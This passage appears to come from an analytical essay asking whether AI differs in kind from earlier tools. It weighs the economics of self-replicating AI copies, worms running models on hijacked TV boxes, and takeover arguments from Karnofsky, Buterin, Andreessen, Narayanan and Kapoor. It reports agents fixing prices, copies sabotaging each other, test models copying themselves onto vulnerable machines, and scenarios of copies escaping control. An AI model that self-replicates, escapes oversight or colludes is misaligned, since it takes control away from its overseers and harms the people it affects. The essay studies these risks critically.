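Erdil assumed that an H100 costs $2 an hour. To cover this, a copy with a chip to itself must earn $48 a day, and a copy of Mistral Large 4, which needs 14 chips, must earn $672. To multiply, copies must earn more, because each also has to pay for its successor's first days. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how Anthropic imagines a copy earning money by selling its work through a freelancing website.

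A copy of an open-weight model would be a poor competitor because anyone else can rent a chip and offer the same model's work, which pushes the price of that work towards the cost of the chips. A copy that has to hide its identity would probably also pay more for its computers and have trouble getting paid. It could make a profit only by doing something its competitors cannot or will not do, such as fraud.

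In 2024, METR analyzed whether AI copies outside anyone's control could earn enough money, for example through scams, to buy or rent chips, and whether they could survive shutdown attempts by spreading across many hidden sites. It called this rogue replication, and tentatively found no decisive barrier to a large population of such copies if the models were capable enough. Today's small open models are the easiest to copy, but they are also the least able to earn the money they would need. The models most likely to earn it belong to companies that keep the weights secret.

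Stealing computing power avoids the rent, but the stolen devices may be worth very little. At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 TV boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day, which would sell for about seven cents at the price Mistral charges for its much stronger Large 4. A million such boxes could run about 67,000 copies. Together they would produce 26,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 500 copies running at ordinary speed in a data centre. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was producing more than 8,000 times as many tokens a second in the autumn of 2025.

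A model split across many devices is also fragile. If each of 15 devices is online 95 per cent of the time, all 15 are online together only 46 per cent of the time. Spare devices holding the same parts of the model would help, but each running copy would then need more devices.

Newer household devices could be more useful to an AI worm, because some security cameras and video-conferencing systems now contain chips for running small models. Data-centre chips would be far more valuable. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, although the company thinks future systems might target them. Data-centre operators charge customers for every hour a chip is in use, so they have a strong reason to notice unpaid use.

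Hijacked devices can do harm even if they earn no money. Criminals have long used networks of insecure cameras and TV boxes, called botnets, to send spam and flood websites with traffic. These attacks don't require a language model, so the amount of text the devices can produce is a poor measure of the damage they could do.

### The speed of an AI worm

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, a worm that started on 15 devices would need 16 doublings, or about seven weeks, to reach a million. At its early rate, the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled 16 times in a little over two minutes.

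The slower pace gives defenders time to act. With a doubling time of three days, each copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days. If defenders removed copies sooner than that on average, the reproduction number would fall below one. For a company with a security team, 4.3 days is a long time, but nobody may look at a TV box in a home for years, so a slow worm could still spread there.

AI worms are also easier to detect on a network. According to TechRadar, a worm becomes more conspicuous the faster it spreads, which favours defenders. It would have to send several gigabytes of files to each new device, and the parts of a model split across devices would exchange unusual traffic as they worked. An internet provider might notice this even if the device's owner did not. Zhou and Freeman note that a copy could instead download the weights from a public website. However, the website could refuse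 to supply them.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In early 2025, Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest risk level. OpenAI's framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk.

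At least two of these companies appear to have given self-replication less weight since then. According to Live in the Future, a website critical of the changes, Anthropic's framework of February 2026 no longer lists self-replication among the abilities that require ASL-3 protections, one of its stricter sets of safeguards. The site also says that OpenAI has reclassified self-replication as a research topic, so the company could still release a model that showed the ability. These changes don't mean that the companies have stopped studying the subject, and Anthropic ran experiments on it in October.

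The website presents the changes as companies relaxing their rules just as models became able to break them. The timing fits, but it doesn't show why the companies made the changes. A company could reasonably argue that a model with several trillion parameters, running on guarded servers, is unlikely to spread by itself, and that the danger is theft of its weights. That argument is weaker if the model can install somebody else's model on a vulnerable machine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test.

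A developer's framework also covers only its own models. An AI worm of the kind Zhou and Freeman describe would use small open-weight models that anyone can download, such as Gemma or Qwen, which Anthropic can't withdraw. Anthropic therefore recommends making devices harder to break into. It also recommends preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

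## Difference in kind or difference of degree

A worm that ran small AI models on household devices would cause a lot of trouble, but most people who call AI a new kind of thing are making a larger claim. Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity, and Vitalik Buterin argues that it could replace us as the planet's dominant species. Their opponents reply that AI is a technology like others, which people own and can control. Both sides mix claims about copying and speed with claims about skill, motives and institutions.

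### Karnofsky's four premises

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat all of humanity even if no AI were cleverer than a person. He assumes that AI systems can do what skilled people do, that there are very many of them, that they act together, and that they act against us. He compares this to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

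Karnofsky argues at length only that there would be large numbers of AIs. He assumes that they have human-level skill and, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons they would do so for later essays. In reply to people who think we could simply unplug hostile AIs, he argues that by then firms will have built them into the whole economy, and that the AIs could persuade or trick people into renting servers for them.

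Large numbers alone don't make a population a threat. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, over three for every person, but they are no threat because they can't plan or organise. A small group can also control a much larger one, as when about a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service, backed by an army, governed nearly 300 million people around 1900. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on AIs' skill and coordination at least as much as on their numbers.

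None of the four properties implies skill, because copies share the original's gaps in ability no matter how many there are or how fast they run. Evidence that AI can do what skilled people do has to come from tests of particular models on particular work.

Cheap copying and parallel running support the claim about numbers, as far as the supply of chips allows. Self-replication matters less to that claim than one might expect, because Karnofsky thinks people will make most of the copies themselves, for profit. He mentions self-copying AI mainly when discussing the opposite case, in which people create few AIs. He considers that case more dangerous in many ways, since a single AI would then have little competition for server space.

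It is less clear whether copies would act together. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model sabotaged each other when their orders conflicted, while agents that set prices in a simulated market colluded. But having the same weights makes one kind of joint failure more likely. If a firm employs a thousand people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to sabotage it, it should expect about ten saboteurs, and the chance that all thousand are saboteurs is one in 10^2000. If it instead runs a thousand copies of a model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that training left such a willingness in the weights, the expected number is still ten, but the firm will have either none or a thousand. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their instructions and the text they have read affect what they do.

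A common objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have AI, so the systems will balance each other. He answers that if the AIs are willing to coordinate against us, only the total number and resources of AIs and people matter. This repeats his premise about coordination without defending it. Models from different companies do make many of the same errors, but a shared misreading of a legal term doesn't show that they would take the same side in a conflict.

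The last premise, that AIs act against people, needs separate support. A harmful goal could come from training that went wrong, or from a person who gave harmful instructions. Speed and numbers increase the damage such a goal could do, but they don't make the goal more likely. Copying could make it more likely only through natural selection, if competition favours systems that pursue their own spread. Developers can resist that by choosing which models to continue.

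Karnofsky thinks people should worry before this question is settled, because few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and it would be odd to build one and then ask why it would be dangerous. This is sensible if AI could win a fight against humanity, but whether it could win depends on the premises about skill and coordination, and he assumed both.

### Labour without workers

The strongest argument for a difference in kind is that copying a model multiplies labour as well as information, if the model can reliably apply what it knows across a wide range of work. A hospital that needed more diagnoses could then rent chips to run more copies instead of waiting for new doctors. This argument does not assume that AI is hostile.

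The properties also strengthen one another, because some of the results that matter are products of several factors. Take a program that copies itself. If it makes a attempts a day, each with a chance p of success, and survives for T days, its reproduction number is

R = a × p × T

A program that tries to copy itself once every five days, succeeds a tenth of the time and lasts 15 days makes 0.3 copies on average (R = 0.3), so it dies out. If its attempt rate, success rate and lifespan all double, R is 2.4 and the program spreads. A faster model can make more attempts, and a more skilled one can succeed more often and hide for longer. Each improvement is a matter of degree, but together they turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

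Paid work has a similar threshold. Suppose a copy costs 48 dollars a day to run, does 40 tasks a day, gets half of them right, and sells each of those results for 2 dollars. It earns 40 dollars a day, 8 less than it costs. If the number of tasks, the price and the share it gets right all rise by a fifth, it earns about 69 dollars, and its owner has a reason to start another. Prices would fall as copies multiplied, so this growth would eventually stop, but until then the owner could add copies without having to find, train or house workers.

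The weak point in this case is how much human work each new unit still needs. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google had also added measures against cheating after an earlier run, and had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still counted the project as evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck.

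The prompt resembles Romer's disk-drive design because people had to write it only once. Google could run it again with no further human work, but a second copy of the same operating system would be worth almost nothing, and somebody would have to write new instructions to get a different program. Human work per unit is therefore close to zero when the units are alike, such as answers to thousands of similar customer letters, but much higher when each job is new, unless a model can also work out what is wanted.

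### Institutions that count heads

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider another way copying could break with the past. They suppose that some future AI systems have interests that count morally, as those of people and animals do. Many of our moral rules assume facts about human biology, such as that people reproduce slowly and that nobody needs vastly more than anyone else. If somebody mass-produced digital minds, the minds' combined moral claims could soon outweigh those of everyone alive.

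Voting shows the difficulty. Suppose an election is decided by 100,000 votes, and each running copy of a model has one. At an estimated 7 to 40 copies of GPT-5 per H100 chip, a campaign would need between 2,500 and about 14,000 chips. Renting them for a day at two dollars an hour per chip would cost roughly 120,000 to 690,000 dollars, and the campaign could switch the copies off afterwards. Election law has never had to guard against this because human populations take decades to double.

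Welfare payments have the same weakness. At those prices, a copy costs about 36 to 206 dollars a month to run. If a government paid every mind 1,000 dollars a month, one copy's payment would cover the running costs of about 5 to 28 copies, and making more copies would be profitable until the fund was empty.

Nobody gives models votes or benefits, and most people would refuse to. Shulman and Bostrom think refusing could be a terrible wrong if the systems have interests, but that simply extending human rules to them could be disastrous for people. They suggest that a compromise might require little sacrifice. If AI made the world enormously richer, people could live very well on one ten-thousandth of its resources, and digital minds would lose almost nothing by giving that up. This depends on the growth coming first and on people still being able to enforce the deal.

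Companies are artificial persons that anyone can duplicate, and the law has already dealt with them. One owner can register a thousand in a few weeks, and each can sign contracts and sue. Legislators respond by denying companies the vote, and tax authorities often look through them to their owners. Both could treat copies of an AI system the same way, by counting the owner instead of each copy, as long as the copies have no claims of their own.

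Easy impersonation is a problem even without moral claims, and it predates language models. When the American telecommunications regulator asked the public about its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake and a single college student had generated over 7 million with simple software. Language models can make such comments varied and persuasive, and so harder to filter, but the regulator's trouble began when it relied on counts that software could inflate.

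### Buterin's exception for AI

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) replies to Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favour of faster technological progress. Buterin agrees with much of it. He thinks technology has done far more good than harm, and that even a ten-year delay usually does a lot of damage. Social media, guns, the printing press and the wheel all upset societies, he writes, and the pessimists about them were wrong on balance. But he puts AI in a smaller class because it is "a new type of mind" that could surpass us mentally and become the new apex species.

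The other events he puts in this class are the origin of life, multicellular life surpassing single cells, humans surpassing monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook human strength. The first three are biological, and the organisms involved had evolved to survive and reproduce. Only the Industrial Revolution involved tools, and people still run the factories.

Buterin's argument doesn't rely on how easily AI can be copied. He comes closest to the subject in a passage about protecting people by uploading their minds to computers and making backups. He mentions speed once, writing that somebody will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and that people using tools with their hands could not compete with it. He uses this to recommend connecting brains to computers, after he has already made the exception for AI. He bases the exception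 on intelligence and on the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. A superintelligent system might therefore take the resources and treat people as a threat.

The properties matter more to his other fear, that a few people could rule everyone else. He writes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, so the same techniques might let a five-person board control a country. Rulers have always needed officials to watch the population and soldiers to fight for them, and those people can refuse. A ruler who could run more copies of an AI instead would not need their consent. Adding units would no longer require adding people, and this would be dangerous even if every copy did exactly as it was told.

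Buterin also argues that people could not stay in charge of much cleverer machines for long, because the person giving the orders would know less than the machine, and societies that let machines decide would outcompete those that did not. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, calls this argument plausible but narrower than it seems. Chess is very competitive and computers play it vastly better than people, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship.

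Nielsen's chess example works because the organisers decide who may play, and spectators want to watch people. An army or an investment fund has no such rule, and one that relies on slower human judgment may lose to a rival that doesn't. So the example shows that people can keep control where an institution requires it and its members gain nothing by breaking the rule.

More recently, Anthropic's Jack Clark has described AI as a creature. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he writes that people want to believe the creature is only a pile of clothes on a chair, and that they will certainly lose if they do. Like Buterin, he claims that AI is a new sort of being, a description that would fit a single copy running slowly on one computer as well as a million fast ones.

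### Andreessen on code that wants nothing

Andreessen takes the opposite view of what AI is. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, unlike animals, which have fought for survival through billions of years of evolution. Fortune (2023) reports that he thinks AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but still only a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

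This directly answers Karnofsky's last premise. A model's weights do not guarantee a drive to survive, and people who fear such a drive have to explain where it would come from. Andreessen's point about evolution is also fair as long as developers decide which models to continue.

But a program can do harm without wanting anything, as the Slammer worm did. An agent following an instruction can also produce results that nobody intended. Anthropic's agents, told to maximise their profits, fixed prices, and the effect on customers is the same whether or not the agents "wanted" the money.

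Ownership is a weaker safeguard than Andreessen suggests. NAB Amplify quotes him as writing that people own and control AI "like any other technology". Knight Capital owned its trading program but could not stop it in time. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot control what happens to the copies. Secure ownership is part of the problem in the five-person board scenario that Buterin fears, because the board would own the machines.

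### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes the essay as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of events separates a new ability from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They do not say that AI is unimportant or that its progress will stop.

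A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Developers build a model, then turn it into a usable product. People then have to learn to use the product, and finally organisations and laws have to change to accommodate it. A better model speeds up only some of these stages. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

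A developer can make copies of a model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and little may change. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users, but apparently about a year to gain the next 100 million. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used a chatbot to help with diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 per cent in a year.

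These figures show how much of a copy's potential work can go unused, but they predate today's agents. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so adoption is not slow everywhere. AI companies also face fewer of these barriers in their own laboratories, since they build the products and set the rules. Rapid growth in the number of useful copies would be easiest there, and it could affect later models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the software to limit even AI that improves itself, but concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

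They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, quotes their prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI. On this view, a million copies of an AI system have only the power that people allow them. The guide adds that people can keep AI under control without first making its goals match ours, and that this does not seem particularly hard.

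This describes what organisations can do more reliably than what they will do. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as AI produced more of them. If firms keep reducing review to match the pace of the copies, people will have formal control over work that nobody has looked at. But the company still had the authority to require a review of every change, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this authority is what matters.

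Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is continuous with the past. That is correct, but the guide denies that it sorts technologies into normal and abnormal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and one could agree with that while believing that AI has properties no earlier tool had.

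*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will do if machines replace human minds as they once replaced human muscles. When muscle power lost its value, people moved to work that needed their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to move again, this time to directing AI. That move works only if AI is bad at directing AI, or if people choose to keep the job for themselves, as they have kept the chess championship.

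Slow adoption also gives no protection against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 essay answering Derek Thompson. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for regulators. The risk from attackers depends on whether a new ability helps attack or defence more, and on how well society has prepared. Thompson accepts that AI looks normal in the economy so far, but thinks its risks make it abnormal, because dangers can emerge that even its developers did not foresee.

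Kapoor and Narayanan respond by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of those weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, they write, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They therefore prefer stronger defences throughout society to attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Others cite easy copying as evidence that AI is abnormal, but it also supports this case for ordinary measures such as patching software, since a stolen or published model is much easier to pass on than uranium.

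### Drexler on capacity

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose writing on nanotechnology influenced Joy, questions whether copies form a population. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later essays, he describes advanced AI as a supply of services, each of which takes a task with a limited budget and time, returns a result and stops. On this view, the copies running at any moment are a pool of capacity, like the lines in a telephone exchange.

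The hardware calculations support him. The same chips can run hundreds of slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. An operator can change the number of copies by changing a setting, so comparing "hundreds of millions of copies" with the number of people on Earth is misleading.

The comparison with an exchange fits a chatbot better than it fits agents that work for days, leave notes for their successors and divide a project among themselves. Customers want such agents because they need less attention. Drexler could reply that people still set the task and can end it, and that an organisation can complete long projects by linking many short ones. But developers choose whether to build systems that way, and competition may push them towards long-running agents.

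A model that spreads as a worm is different because its copies start other copies on machines without the owners' knowledge, so no operator decides how many there are. The formula for the reproduction number applies to these copies as it does to bacteria, whether or not any single copy has lasting goals. Whether a model is better described as capacity or as a population can therefore depend on whether it runs in its developer's data centre or spreads across hijacked devices.

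### The properties one at a time

For each property, the answer depends on which of the three meanings of "different in kind" applies. The table lists the answers alongside the nearest precedent, based on what people have built and measured so far.

| Property | Nearest precedent | A property no earlier tool had? | Past a threshold where behaviour changes? | Further units without more people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
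| Cheap copying | Software, including calculators and chess programs, which already stored some skills | No, though one file now holds a much wider range of skills | Not by itself, since a stored copy does nothing | Yes for stored copies; running copies need chips |
| Speed | Calculators and trading programs | No | Yes where machines act before people can judge, but trading programs got there first | Mostly no, since people who check the work become the slow part |
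| Parallel running | Jacquard looms and server farms | No | Not shown; coordination often costs more as teams of agents grow | Yes for separate, similar tasks with automatic checks; otherwise only partly |
| Self-replication | Computer worms, and living cells | No | Worms did this in 1988; AI has managed it only against test machines | Yes on computers that already exist, but no machine makes its own chips |

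The column about new properties is the easiest to settle, and every answer in it counts against AI being different in kind. The last column is more interesting. Its answers depend on the kind of work, and they are the most likely to change, since better automatic checks would make some partial answers definite.

### Old properties in a new combination

The Slammer worm had all four properties together. It was easy to copy, fast, ran on many machines at once and spread by itself, though it could do only one thing. Someone who accepts the table can still say that no earlier tool combined the four properties, but as it stands that claim is false.

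The claim that AI differs in kind becomes plausible for a system that combines copying, speed, parallel running and replication with the ability to do general intellectual work. But in that case the new element is the range of skills. The other four properties determine how much of that skill the world gets, and they would make little difference if the skill were narrow. Buterin, who hardly mentions copying, therefore has a better basis for his argument than those who begin with the number of copies.

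An unprecedented combination of properties does not prove that AI differs in kind from earlier tools, because every new machine combines old properties. Gutenberg's printing press used metal casting, paper, oil-based ink and a screw press like those used to make wine, all of which already existed. The printing press still changed Europe, so this argument gives little reason to expect AI's effects to be small.

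AI's combination of abilities might let a firm add skilled work without adding people, which no one of those abilities could do alone. A calculator does skilled work, but a person has to choose each sum. A computer worm adds copies without people, but the copies do no useful work. A human workforce can do nearly anything, but it grows slowly. A system that could take on varied work, check it, and do more of it whenever somebody bought more chips would do something none of these three can. Bun's 64 copies came close to this for one unusually well-defined project, though Sumner still spent most of the 11 days watching them.

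No single system yet has all the properties at full strength. The most skilled models have no access to their own weights. The models that have copied themselves in tests are smaller, and so is the very fast Codex-Spark. The case for a difference in kind therefore depends partly on a forecast that one system will combine these properties. There is some evidence for this, since a small new Qwen model copied itself more often in Palisade's test than a much larger earlier one.

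Even if they do come together, people will have the same copies to defend themselves with. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that advances in AI often improve what people can do, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI tools. Suppose one copy in a hundred escapes control. The other 99 can look for it, patch the machines it might attack and do the work it was meant to do. Karnofsky's comparison of all AIs with all people leaves this out because he assumes that the AIs are on one side.

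This defence is weakest when the copies share the fault that caused the trouble. If the willingness to escape comes from the weights, the other 99 copies may have it too. They could then all fail together, as in the firm with either no saboteurs or a thousand. Limits on what a program may access avoid this problem because they don't depend on any model's judgment.
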